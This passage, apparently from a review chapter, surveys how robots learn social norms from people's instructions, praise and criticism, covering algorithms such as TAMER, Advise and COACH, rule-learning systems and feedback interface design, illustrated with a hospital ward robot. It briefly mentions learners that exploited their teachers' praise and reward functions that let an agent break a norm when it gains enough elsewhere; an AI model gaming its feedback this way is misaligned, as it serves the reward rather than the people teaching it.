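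To test the idea, 80 people watched a video in which a man alone in an office asks a robot to steal the cash box. Half saw the robot ask whether he meant the green one or the red one. The other half saw it say that it couldn't steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible (Bayes factor 18.7) and were much surer that the robot would disapprove of it. They also thought the robot was more intelligent and its response more appropriate.

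This experiment partly fills the gap left by the other two. Everyone heard the same request, so the request alone can't explain the difference. But the researchers didn't ask people their views before the video, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing while the question did nothing to weaken it. A third group whose video stopped right after the request would help separate these possibilities.

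The fix also works only for norms the robot already has. If a nurse tells a robot that knows nothing about privacy to leave a patient's chart on the counter, and there are two counters, both in view of visitors, the robot will ask "Left or right?" However carefully it checks, it won't find anything wrong with either. This is likely to happen often with a robot that is still learning norms. People may read less into the question if they know the robot is a trainee, but these experiments didn't test that.

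A learner could ask about the norm as well as the object: "Is it all right to leave a chart where visitors can see it?" Asking this doesn't suggest that the robot is willing to leave the chart there, and the nurse's answer would teach it the rule. Jackson planned to study a similar question, "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" The robot would still need some reason to suspect a problem, because asking about every request would annoy the nurse.

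## Algorithms that learn norms from instruction and evaluation

When the nurse says "good" at Ms. Jones's door, how the robot changes its policy depends on what its programmers assumed about teachers. They might have assumed that she always responds to the same action in the same way, or that she judges it against what the robot usually does. If they assumed wrong, the robot can learn the wrong behaviour even if the nurse teaches sensibly.

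Three algorithms, TAMER, Advise and COACH, show how much this assumption matters. Their original tasks did not involve norms, but a method that learns norms from both instruction and evaluation uses essentially the same update as COACH.

### Three readings of "good"

TAMER treats feedback as something to predict. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for people who know a task but may not know how to program. In its simplest form, the robot keeps an estimate H(s, a) of the feedback it will get for action a in situation s. After each response h, it moves the estimate part of the way towards h:

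H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (h − H(s, a))

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. The robot then chooses the action with the highest estimate. It ignores any praise it might get later, because TAMER is based on the assumption that teachers already consider long-term effects when they respond. A TAMER robot therefore has no incentive to be rude just to earn praise for apologising.

It has trouble with a teacher whose praise fades. Suppose the nurse's early feedback taught the robot to expect +8.8 for knocking and waiting and +4.8 for knocking and entering at once, as in the earlier example of policy-dependent feedback. The robot waits every time, the nurse gets used to it, and her praise drops to +0.8. With α = 0.5, the estimate for waiting falls to 4.8 after the first faint "good" and to 2.8 after the second. That is below the estimate for entering at once, so the robot stops waiting. The nurse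 responds with −3.2, which lowers the estimate for entering at once to 0.8. The robot goes back to waiting, but only after the fading praise has led it to walk in on Ms. Jones.

Advise treats feedback as a label that marks an action as right or wrong. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the teacher knows the right action, but that each label reaches the robot correctly only with probability C. If Δ(a) is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the feedback policy is

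π(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

The robot multiplies this by the policy it has learned from its own experience. With C = 0.8 and three possible actions, one "right" label for knocking raises its probability from 33 to 67 percent. If C were 0.5, the labels would be random and wouldn't change the policy.

This method doesn't convert "right" into a reward, so programmers don't have to decide whether it is worth 1 point or 1,000. Griffith and colleagues tested rival methods that do, and had to tune this number separately for each game.

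Advise works poorly when a teacher praises improvements. If the nurse says "right" five times when the robot knocks and enters at once, the robot's estimate that this is correct rises to about 99.9 percent, and it takes five "wrongs" to bring the estimate back to 50 percent. A bigger problem for norms is that the formula assumes only one action is right in each situation. Suppose the robot may either knock or wait in the corridor, and the nurse has praised knocking ten times and waiting seven times. The robot calculates that knocking is 64 times as likely as waiting to be the right action, although both are fine. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues preserved the assumption by slightly penalising all but one of the equally good actions.

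COACH treats feedback as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the robot's usual behaviour. It descends from methods in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse they turned out than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if people's feedback follows the advantage, the robot doesn't need a critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives the core rule, which amounts to

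θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, f is the feedback, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of action a. Praise moves θ in this direction, and criticism moves it in the opposite direction. Fading praise does no harm, because the policy doesn't change when f is zero.

A teacher who keeps praising merely acceptable behavior can mislead COACH. Suppose the robot is equally likely to wait or to enter at once after knocking, and the nurse says "good" to both. If the robot's first try is to enter at once, one "good" with a step size of 1 raises the probability of entering at once again from 50 to 73 percent, and a second raises it to 82 percent. The robot may settle on whichever action it tried first. A nurse whose feedback followed the advantage would have praised entering at once less over time.

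| | TAMER | Advise | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "good" means | Expect this response again | This was the right action | This was better than usual |
| Teacher it suits | Responds to each action in the same way every time | Labels one right action per situation | Compares each action with the robot's habits |
| Teacher who breaks it | Praises less as the robot improves | Praises improvements, or several acceptable actions | Keeps praising whatever is acceptable |

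Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with methods that convert labels into rewards or values, using small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger and labels from a simulated teacher. On their scale, 0 is what the program achieved without feedback and 1 is the best possible result. With a teacher who always commented and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Adding the feedback to the game's own reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. With a teacher who commented half the time and was right 80 percent of the time, Advise still did better than that method in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

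Advise's clearest advantage was that an unreliable teacher did little harm to its learning. With such a teacher, some rival methods learned much less than they would have without one, while Advise never fell more than 0.01 below the level reached without a teacher. But the researchers had given Advise the teacher's reliability, and a robot on a hospital ward would have to estimate this for each nurse.

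The mathematics of COACH also depends on what the feedback represents. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH, a variant that credits each response to earlier actions as well as the latest one, converges if the feedback equals the advantage. The average advantage of the robot's own future actions is zero, so the later feedback credited to an earlier action averages to zero. This argument doesn't cover praise for anything acceptable, because the average of that feedback is above zero.

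All three rules also depend on identifying which action the teacher is responding to. COACH assumes that the teacher has a fixed reaction time, which the original researchers set to 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports that a delay of just over a second worked for its task and trainers. Neither delay would work for a nurse who waits until the robot has left Ms. Jones's room before telling it that it was rude.

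### Adding instructions

An instruction leaves less to interpret, but the robot still has to learn from it. A robot that only obeys will go through one door politely but may not do the same at the next. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* describes two ways to give an instruction a lasting effect. The robot can treat it as a reward for the named action, or it can build a separate model of what the teacher tends to say and use that model alongside its own policy.

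Hsiung and colleagues use one procedure to learn from both instruction and evaluation. The robot computes the long-term value Q of each action under its current guess at the reward function, then forms a policy by giving each action a probability proportional to exp(Q). Each instruction or evaluation changes the guess, which in turn changes the policy.

If the teacher names an action a*, the robot changes the reward function to increase log π(a* | s). If she gives a score f for the action a that the robot took, the robot changes the reward function to increase f × log π(a | s). The second rule has the same form as COACH's. Since f can be any number, the teacher can criticise mildly or severely.

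A simplified example shows how each kind of lesson changes the robot's behavior. The robot has three equally likely actions and learns a score for each one directly, without a reward function, using a step size of 1. An instruction raises the score of the named action by 1 minus its probability and lowers each other score by that action's probability. If the nurse instructs action 1, the scores change from 0, 0 and 0 to 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Their exponentials are 1.95, 0.72 and 0.72, so the probability of action 1 rises to 1.95/3.38, or about 58 percent.

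| Lesson | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Instruct action 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Praise action 1 with +1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Criticise action 2 with −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Criticise action 2 with −2 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Criticise action 2, then action 3, with −1 each | 61% | 17% | 22% |

Praise has exactly the same effect as an instruction, but the nurse can only praise an action after the robot has tried it. Criticizing action 2 makes it less likely but doesn't show whether action 1 or action 3 is right, and harsher criticism still leaves those two tied. Criticizing actions 2 and 3 once each makes action 1 slightly more likely than one instruction does, but the robot has to make both mistakes first, which could startle two patients on a ward.

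Instructions have a much greater advantage over criticism when the robot almost always chooses the wrong action. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* predicts that COACH's updates will become very small when an action's probability is close to 0 or 1, which would make it hard for a teacher to correct the robot. The same arithmetic supports this prediction. If the robot rolls in 99 percent of the time and splits the rest between knocking and turning back, one criticism of −1 lowers the 99 percent only to 98.985, so a nurse who only criticizes the robot might reasonably conclude that it can't learn. One instruction to knock lowers it to about 95 percent.

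These figures come from learning the scores directly. In the full method, a lesson changes the reward function, so it can affect what the robot does elsewhere. If the robot learns that a type of room has a low reward, it will avoid every room of that type, including rooms where nobody has taught it anything. The robot therefore needs much less teaching, but one careless remark can change its behavior across the whole ward.

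### The grid-world simulation

Hsiung and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 5 by 10 cells, where the agent had to learn which of five colours marked the goal and which marked forbidden rooms. All the teachers were programs, although they write in the abstract that the robot "can learn from humans". The study therefore shows only that the method can learn from teachers that behave as its designers specified.

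After training the agent, the researchers started it from each of the 50 cells and had it take the action it rated highest at every step. They measured its average number of violations and counted the starting cells from which it reached the goal. They repeated the training 50 times for each type of teacher and varied how much weight the agent gave to future rewards.

Policy-dependent feedback from a teacher who considered long-term consequences gave inconsistent results. Agents tended either to reach the goal or to follow the rules, but not both. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the agent interpreting her score as feedback on the immediate consequence of its latest action rather than on the long run.

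The teacher that judged only the latest action did better, and violations stayed low for both far-sighted and short-sighted agents. This doesn't establish that policy-dependent feedback is bad for learning norms, because the two teachers differed in several ways. The successful one also ignored the long run, and only it had a separate penalty for breaking a rule. That penalty may be the main reason its agents broke so few rules.

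The researchers then had the successful type of teacher mix its scores with instructions in various proportions. The proportions made only a modest difference. More instruction tended to reduce violations, more evaluation tended to help agents reach the goal, and 70 percent instruction with 30 percent evaluation seemed the best compromise.

A nurse shouldn't treat 70/30 as a target, since the programs mixed the two at random. Hsiung and colleagues expect that people's more systematic choices may teach the agent even better or faster. That is possible, but the human evidence suggests that people's standards shift with the learner's behaviour, while the successful teacher's standards stayed fixed.

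### Feedback about whole rooms

In the follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, the agent learned faster and performed better when teachers could comment on whole rooms instead of individual steps.

This is probably because a comment on a step is only indirect evidence about a rule. If the nurse tells the robot to turn left outside a store cupboard, she may want it to keep out of the cupboard, or the lift may simply be on the left. The robot has to see several such turns before it can tell which reason applies. If she says "The cupboard is off limits", it learns the rule from one statement. That statement is closer to what Sumers and colleagues call a description, which gives information about the reward function, whereas an instruction gives information about the policy.

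Room-level feedback requires the robot and the nurse to divide the ward in the same way. It also suits norms about where to go better than norms about how to behave there. For example, the robot may enter Ms. Jones's room, but only if it knocks.

### Learning from more kinds of feedback

People also teach robots by correcting them, comparing their attempts and telling them to stop. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used simulated feedback of six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. The researchers trained a separate reward function on each kind for simulated walking robots, driving tasks and a robot arm. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best, and descriptions still worked well when the researchers added errors. However, each simulated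 description gave the average reward for a cluster of similar situations, which most people could not provide.

Metz and colleagues then combined all six reward functions by averaging their predictions. For one walking robot, the combination did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but for another it did no better than a single kind did on average, and sometimes worse.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, learn one reward function from all the feedback instead. For each kind, they specify how probable a response is if a given reward function R is the true one. The evidence then combines by multiplication:

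P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R)

The probabilities determine how many ratings a demonstration is worth, so nobody has to decide this. On one grid task, averaging separate reward functions reached 55 percent of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, while learning them jointly reached 100 percent. The agent learned clearly what to avoid from the simulated teachers' stops but learned little about what to do instead, as with the criticism in the three-action example.

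The combined method kept at least 90 percent of its performance when the researchers made the comparisons, ratings or stops less reliable than the model assumed, but only 38 to 50 percent when they did the same to the demonstrations. The agent had just one demonstration in these grid tasks, so a bad one could lower its performance a lot. This is a concern for a ward, because demonstrations by non-experts can include hesitation and slips at the controls. A robot should probably not trust a demonstration more than a clear "no" merely because it contains more detail.

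All this feedback was synthetic, and none of it came from teachers whose standards changed. The formula assumes that the reward function alone determines how likely each response is. That doesn't hold for a nurse whose praise also depends on the robot's recent habits, so the method would have to account for them too.

### Learners that store explicit rules

A robot can also store norms as statements that it can look up. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that learns rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that the robot mustn't throw away anything that belongs to somebody. In the demonstration, a user stops a Baxter robot from throwing away his object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot learns from this that the object belongs to him, that it mustn't throw this object away, and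 that it mustn't throw away his things in general.

Tan and colleagues' robot can learn a rule that somebody states, or infer one from cases in which people allowed or forbade an action. They assume that people who state a rule often leave out its exceptions, so the robot will narrow a rule that conflicts with earlier cases but won't broaden it. For example, someone who says "don't touch my stuff" may mean "not while I'm using it", but hardly ever means "don't touch anyone's stuff".

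If the robot isn't sure who owns a wallet, the rule against throwing it away applies only to a degree. With a 75 percent chance that the wallet belongs to someone, the rule gets a value of 0.75, and the robot obeys it if that value exceeds a threshold the user has set. If someone tells the robot not to throw away a cup, and it knows no other reason for the ban, it infers that the cup has an owner.

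An unexpected "no" is therefore ambiguous, because the robot may have the wrong rule or be wrong about who owns the object. Tan and colleagues use a rough test: if more than 10 percent of what people have told the robot conflicts with its rules, it looks for new rules, and otherwise it revises its beliefs about ownership. The nurse's "that was rude" is ambiguous in a similar way, because the robot may have misread the context or may lack the norm.

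In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, the system predicted 99.5 percent of permissions correctly when given the permissions for every block and all the owners. With permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, it predicted 78.7 percent correctly, compared with 58.3 percent for a robot that treated everything as allowed. In another test, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to and received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that learned no norms.

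*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes an agent that learns rules only from demonstrations, not from instruction or evaluation. The agent watches others perform a task in a simulated supermarket. If they always take the same action in a given state, it records that action as obligatory there. If they take different actions, it records all of them as permitted. It treats anything it hasn't seen as forbidden.

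After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a shopping basket, the agent had an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 states in which it had to act. It had little left to learn and completed the task nearly every time from the start. An ordinary learner took about 1,500 attempts to do well, but it had no demonstrations, so the comparison somewhat favors the agent. The demonstrators were trained programs that had learned the norms from penalties for breaking them.

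Most of these "obligations" are hardly norms. If every demonstrator walks around the same side of a shelf, the agent records this as a duty, although it may only be the shortest route, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge. In the terms of Malle and colleagues, the agent mistakes prevalence for deontic force. A second procedure looks for what changes between the places that all demonstrators visit. It finds more plausible duties, such as having a basket and paying before leaving, but also a duty to leave the store.

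The two systems have opposite defaults. Tan's robot may do anything that nobody has forbidden, so it would enter an isolation room unless someone had told it not to. Scheutz and Little's agent may do only what it has seen others do. This is safer, but if someone leaves a bed across the corridor and the agent ends up in a position it has never observed, its rules forbid that position and don't specify a way out. A ward robot might use the cautious default near patients and the permissive one in the hallway, and ask for help when it gets stuck.

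### Can one reward function hold norms?

A single reward function was enough to represent the norms in the grid world. The number assigned to a prohibited colour is in effect the prohibition's deontic force. But because the agent adds all rewards into one total, it can break any norm if it gains enough elsewhere. If a robot loses 5 points for entering a forbidden room and 1 point for each step, it will cut through the room whenever going around takes more than five extra steps. A penalty of 1,000 would stop this but would also keep the robot out when a patient inside needs help, unless the reward function treats emergencies separately. Colours can't distinguish emergencies from ordinary situations, so the designers would have to supply features for every circumstance that matters to a norm.

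Correct behaviour doesn't show that the robot has learned the right reward function either, because different reward functions can produce the same policy. One robot may stay out of the store cupboard because cupboards have a low reward, and another because corridors have a high one. The two would behave the same on this ward, but might behave quite differently on one where the only way to the lift leads through another kind of forbidden room. In a related result, Metz and colleagues found that how closely a learned reward function matched the true one was a poor predictor of how well the resulting agent performed.

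Scheutz and Little repeat the more basic objection that an agent with only a reward function can't recognise a conflict between norms or cite a norm to justify what it did. If Ms. Jones asks why the robot came in without knocking, it would be more useful to tell her that the alarm was ringing and that this matters more than knocking than to tell her that entering had the higher value. A reward function also has no obvious place to record who holds a norm or how many people follow it.

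Some numerical methods keep more of this information. *MORAL* (2022) learns from varied demonstrations of norms and keeps a range of possible weights for combining what it learns, so people can adjust the balance afterwards. Its tests include a delivery task and an emergency task in which norms conflict. In earlier work that Scheutz and Little describe, Scheutz's group gave each explicit norm a weight and had the agent minimise the total weight of the norms it broke. When norms were incompatible, the agent suspended as few of them as possible for as short a time as possible.

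The weighted rules seem the better fit for a ward, and they are close to Malle and colleagues' proposal that a robot should keep its total penalty for violations low. They let the nurse make three separate corrections, by relabeling the context, adding a rule or changing a weight. With one reward function, each correction changes the same set of numbers, and she would have to watch the robot at several doors to find out what else had changed. But somebody has to supply the vocabulary for the rules. Tan's robot could learn about ownership because its designers had already given it the word "ownedBy", and a ward robot would need an equivalent for being announced before it could learn that norm.

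## Designing the interface through which people give feedback

A robot may be able to store a new rule, a corrected context and a changed weight separately, but the nurse can correct them separately only if the interface lets her indicate which one is wrong. With just a thumbs up and a thumbs down, she can't tell the robot that it has misjudged the context. Designers decide which feedback channels she has, how finely she can rate an action, what she sees before she responds, how often the robot asks for feedback, how it interprets her silence, and whether anyone trains her. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly with a baking game, a tutoring robot and robot arms at a table, and hardly ever with norms.

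### A separate channel for guidance

Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot that people praised in anticipation of good actions, was a character in the game *Sophie's Kitchen*, where players taught her to bake a cake. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes a first version in which players had only a reward bar for praise and criticism, though they could attach a reward to a specific object. Such a reward would normally be a comment on what Sophie had just done with the object, but 15 of 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Thomaz interprets these rewards as hints about what Sophie should do next.

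Thomaz and Breazeal then added a second channel, which let players right-click on an object to tell Sophie to pay attention to it. Players still praised or criticised her by dragging the mouse. If Sophie has ten possible actions and only two involve the bowl, right-clicking on the bowl narrows her choices to those two.

An expert first trained 20 copies of Sophie, with and without guidance, following a strict protocol meant to show the most that guidance could achieve. Ordinary players then taught her under the same two conditions, and guidance improved learning for them too. The players' result matters more for a ward, where nobody will follow a protocol. The comparison doesn't show why guidance helped. It let players give Sophie new information, but it may also have stopped them from using the reward bar for hints, which she would have treated as feedback on her last action.

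In the first version, players attached fewer rewards to objects in the last quarter of a session than in the first. But their rewards per action rose over the first three quarters, whereas other researchers have seen praise fade. The MIT Media Lab project page *Sophie's Kitchen* attributes changes in how people reward to their improving understanding of the learner. If so, a nurse will probably stop using a button that seems to do nothing, even if its designers consider it useful.

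The best evidence for letting people teach norms through both instruction and evaluation is still that most of Chi and Malle's participants used both when they could. Their robot was scripted, so the study doesn't show that a robot would learn norms better from both than from one.

### How fine the scale should be

Designers must rely largely on inference when choosing between two buttons, a ten-point scale and a slider. A finer scale helps only if the teacher scores consistently enough. Suppose a nurse gives a robot anything from 4 to 7 out of 10 for entering a room in the same partly correct way, depending on her mood. The robot can then learn almost nothing from the difference between a 5 and a 6, and three buttons ("good", "nearly" and "no") would lose little information. People also differ in what they give partial credit for, so the interface should follow "nearly" with a question about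 what was missing.

Words may work better than numbers for expressing how binding a norm is. Malle found that people distinguish fairly clearly between "required", "expected" and "suggested", although his raters were judging the words, not using them as buttons to give feedback. A nurse could choose one of these words when she states a rule, and use the three buttons for individual actions.

### Looking before acting, and undoing afterwards

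Thomaz and Breazeal also had Sophie look at an object before she acted on it. Players with this version gave less guidance when she had few actions to choose from and more when she had many, with the dividing line at three. The gaze therefore moved their guidance towards the moments when she needed it. The statistical tests were one-tailed, so they covered only changes in the predicted direction and were easier to pass than two-tailed tests.

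The gaze also gave players time to step in before a mistake. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* takes this further by redesigning TAMER, the algorithm that predicts a teacher's responses, to accept feedback on what the robot intends to do. The paper points out that people scold a child or a dog for what it seems about to do. A robot that learns from such scolding can learn to avoid an accident without first causing one. But the teacher has to read the robot's intention correctly, and about half of the students who taught the PR2 robot misunderstood its gaze. On a ward, it would be safer for the robot to display a short line of text ("entering room 12") than to look at the door handle.

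In another redesign, criticism made Sophie reverse her last action, for example by putting down something she had just picked up. Sophie learned faster with this undo response, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article on the game. A plausible reason is that undoing the action let her immediately try something else from the same point. It also showed the player that the criticism had an effect.

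Undoing an action is less useful for norms. The robot can back out of Ms. Jones's room, but it has already startled her. Undoing mainly limits the damage and lets the robot try again properly, and giving people the chance to object beforehand is more useful.

Showing the nurse the robot's plan first may have a drawback that these studies didn't test. She may accept a mediocre plan because it is already on the screen, even though she would have suggested a better one if the robot had asked her first. An experiment could show half of the teachers the plan right away and ask the other half what the robot should do before showing it to them. If the first group accepted plans that the second group would have replaced, the robot should sometimes ask for a suggestion before it proposes a plan.

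### The tutoring robot

The fullest test of a robot that proposes its actions took place in two primary schools in Plymouth. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) had a small humanoid robot help children aged 8 to 10 with a touchscreen game about food webs, in which the children kept animals alive by moving them to their food. The robot could encourage or congratulate a child, repeat the rules, draw attention to something or move an animal closer to its food. It had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of objects, and represented each situation with 210 numbers.

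A psychology PhD student used a tablet to teach the robot while it worked with 25 children. She later became an author of the paper, but at the time she didn't know its hypotheses or how the robot learned. The robot started out not knowing what to do, so at first she had to choose its actions. Soon it began to propose actions, which she could accept, refuse or replace. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the proposed action after a short delay.

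When the teacher chose an action, she could also mark which items on the screen were relevant. The robot stored the action with only those items, and later looked for the stored cases most similar to the current situation. This might suit norms well, because the robot would get the context of the norm along with the action. For example, a nurse who says "knock and wait" could tap "closed door" and "patient's room" and leave out the time and the tray.

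Senft and colleagues expected the robot's supervisor to do less as the robot learned, but the numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she refused and actions she chose herself stayed roughly constant over the 25 children. Even so, she said the work became easier, and she began typing notes on a laptop while supervising. Counting button presses evidently misses part of the workload, such as how closely she has to watch.

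In the third session she wrote in her diary, "I'm dismissing robot's suggestion more than I actually want to". From about the twelfth session she let the robot do more, but she later admitted that she still tended to stop its suggestions "even when they are valid". Senft and colleagues attribute this to the robot proposing actions too often for her to judge each one properly. In the first minute of one game with the 23rd child, it made eight proposals. She accepted two, replaced two and told it to wait on the other four. One of those four was to congratulate the child, and she chose that action herself a second and a half later, after the child had fed another animal.

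The robot gave refused actions a negative score, so a refusal could teach it that an action was bad when the teacher was only short of time. The teacher needed a "not now" button, and a nurse with a patient in front of her will need one even more. This is an inference from one teacher's diary, since the study didn't include such a button.

With another 25 children, the robot worked without supervision. It used only kinds of action that the woman who had taught it had demonstrated. Its timing for each kind closely matched hers, but it used most of them more or less often than she had. Children with the supervised or unsupervised robot discovered more correct links between animals and their food during the game than 25 children with a passive robot, which only gave the initial instructions. But the three groups improved about equally on a test of their knowledge of food webs, with average gains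 of 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the unsupervised one and 0.12 with the passive one.

The robot learned a fair imitation of its teacher in a little over three hours. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a random or hand-written set of actions might have helped the children as much, because their study compared the learned behaviour only with doing nothing. Knowing when to encourage a child is a social skill, but it is not quite a norm, because nobody is entitled to demand encouragement at a particular second. Encouraging a child at the wrong moment would have been a little annoying, whereas a robot that entered the wrong hospital room could do harm, so the teacher's tendency to stop the robot too often would be an advantage there.

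### When to ask, and what silence should mean

Whether to ask the nurse depends on how likely the robot is to be wrong, how bad the mistake would be and how much the interruption costs. A simple rule is to ask when

P(mistake) × cost of the mistake > cost of interrupting

Suppose we rate the harm of an interruption at 1, a rude entrance at 20 and taking a lunch tray into an isolation room at 1,000. The robot should ask about the door if it is more than 5 percent likely to be wrong, and about the isolation room if it is more than 0.1 percent likely. This rule assumes that the nurse is available and answers correctly, and that the robot estimates its own errors well. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated approval requests can burden people, and that asking doesn't help if the person lacks the time, context or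 expertise to answer. The paper surveys open problems and does not test how many requests are too many. In the case of the tutoring robot, a proposal every seven or eight seconds was too many even for a teacher with no other job to do.

In Senft and colleagues' design, the robot took silence as permission to act. This reduces the teacher's work, but it is safe only if she is watching. Requiring approval for every action is safer but would soon exhaust a busy nurse. A ward robot could take silence as permission to wait in the corridor, but require a yes before entering a room for the first time.

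Permission to act is also different from evidence that the action was right. If the nurse doesn't object to the robot's plan, the robot may carry it out, but it shouldn't record her silence as approval unless it knows she saw the plan. A tablet could partly establish this by recording whether she opened the message.

### Training the teacher

Explaining a strategy to teachers can make a large difference, as Cakmak and Thomaz found when they told people how to choose their examples. But that was one short lesson about coloured shapes, so it is unclear whether people would remember the strategy a month later or apply it to a task of their own.

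*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk et al., 2026) describes a planned study in which people who care for older adults will guide a pair of robot arms through household tasks in a real house. The participants will include nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, none with a background in robotics or computer science. One of two groups will begin with a training visit, where they try to break tasks down into skills and then watch videos of how an expert does it. Both groups will then teach the robot new tasks. A language model will comment on their plans, and they will be able to watch the robot try what it has learned, either physically or in augmented reality. On the final visit they will choose their own tasks.

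The study has no results yet. It will measure how well the robot performs, how much work the teaching takes and how accurately people predict what the robot can do. The last measure is especially relevant to a nurse deciding whether to leave a robot alone at night. One weakness of the design is that the trained group gets an extra visit, and so more practice with the robot. Moorman and colleagues plan to adjust statistically for the number of visits and demonstrations, but a group that spent the first visit practising without videos would give a clearer answer. Because participants will teach by demonstration, the results may provide little evidence about praise or spoken rules.

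### Changing the person or changing the algorithm

Thomaz and Breazeal watched what players were trying to do with the reward bar and mostly changed Sophie to suit them, rather than training the players to suit the algorithm. Changing the software usually takes less work in the long run. Training 40 nurses on a ward for half an hour each would take 20 hours of staff time, and every new or temporary nurse would add to it, whereas the software only has to be changed once. Training also has to overcome habits that can be stubborn. Participants in Ho and colleagues' study kept praising learners that exploited their praise, even when this stopped the learners from finishing the task.

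But no algorithm can recover information the nurse never gives. If she doesn't mention emergencies, the robot may wait outside while a patient is choking. An explanation can prompt her to show it the exceptions. Some misunderstandings, such as the students' misreading of the PR2's gaze, are also so easy to clear up that building software to work around them makes little sense.

Training people to give feedback is risky when it changes their standard as well as how they express it. Suppose the robot uses COACH, which treats praise as meaning "better than usual", and a trainer tells the nurses to praise every improvement. The feedback would then suit the algorithm, but the nurses may start to treat half-right entrances as acceptable. The norm belongs to the ward, so the people who build the robot shouldn't adjust it for their convenience. A hospital could check whether training had changed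 the standard by asking trained and untrained nurses to sort recorded entrances into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then comparing where the two groups drew the line.

On balance, the algorithm should adapt to how people use praise, criticism and silence. Nurses' training should cover what they can't guess about the robot, such as when it updates, what its signals mean and which kinds of example are hard for it to interpret.

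### Feedback for agents that use language

Designers of language-based agents often ask people to choose the better of two answers or to press a thumbs up or thumbs down. Pairwise choices are easy to give and, as Baraka and colleagues note of rankings, can capture subtle preferences without exact scores. They also note that rankings provide no absolute measure of quality, which is a serious defect when the subject is norms. A common formula for such choices is

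P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the value of an option to the person choosing. Suppose a robot offers to roll into Ms. Jones's room either slowly or fast. If the two plans are worth −4 and −5, the nurse chooses the slow one with a probability of 73 percent. If they are worth 5 and 4, the probability is the same. Her choice depends only on the difference, so it can't tell the robot that both plans are rude. Adding a "neither" button would fix this.

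An agent can tell from a thumbs down that something was wrong, but not what. Mirsky and colleagues point out that feedback may concern a particular action, a mistaken guess about the person's goal, a general preference or the limits of what the agent may do. In their example, a personal assistant that manages a calendar cancels a meeting and gets a thumbs down. It may have chosen the wrong meeting, or it may have been wrong to cancel anything without permission.

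People who are free to use their own words can say which change they want. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 20 people watched a simulated robot arm attempt household tasks. They could interrupt at any time to say what it should do differently, and the robot then tried the step again. They gave 224 corrections over 20 tasks, ranging from two for picking up a can to 37 for seasoning food. The first pass through all the tasks took 13 people, the second took four and the third took three, presumably because there was less left to correct.

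Christie and colleagues' system, MEMO, uses a language model to rephrase each correction, store it and later merge it with related ones. On five new tasks in simulation, it succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent before it had any corrections and 42 percent for the next best method. Merging made much less difference on a real robot arm, where people could still correct the robot as it worked. There, it succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts with merging and 21 without. The researchers didn't compare free-form corrections with ratings or pairwise choices, so the results show only that a robot can use such corrections well.

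Two of MEMO's methods could cause problems when people teach it norms. First, it stores uninterrupted behavior as a successful template and, when merging corrections, drops any that conflict with its templates. This is reasonable when somebody is watching a robot open a bottle. But suppose a ward robot has delivered medication at night ten times by rolling straight in, with no nurse nearby to interrupt. MEMO might store these deliveries as successes and discard the correction "knock first" because it conflicts with them. Second, MEMO removes details that seem too specific to one task, which could include "only on this ward."

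*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses the related problem of how far a correction should extend. In its system, a language model edits the list of things a robot pays attention to. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds the laptop, extends the concern to other electronics and removes an irrelevant bowl. Twelve people typed corrections to a simulated arm and rated this system as better at understanding their intent than one that could only add items (p = 0.006) and one that could only remove them (p = 0.031). The researchers had told participants which preference to teach and shown them the desired movement, so they weren't working out a standard of their own.

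The paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The system also ignores how much something matters, so telling it to "stay even further away" from a laptop it already avoids doesn't make it more cautious. It would therefore learn a norm's context and action but miss its deontic force.

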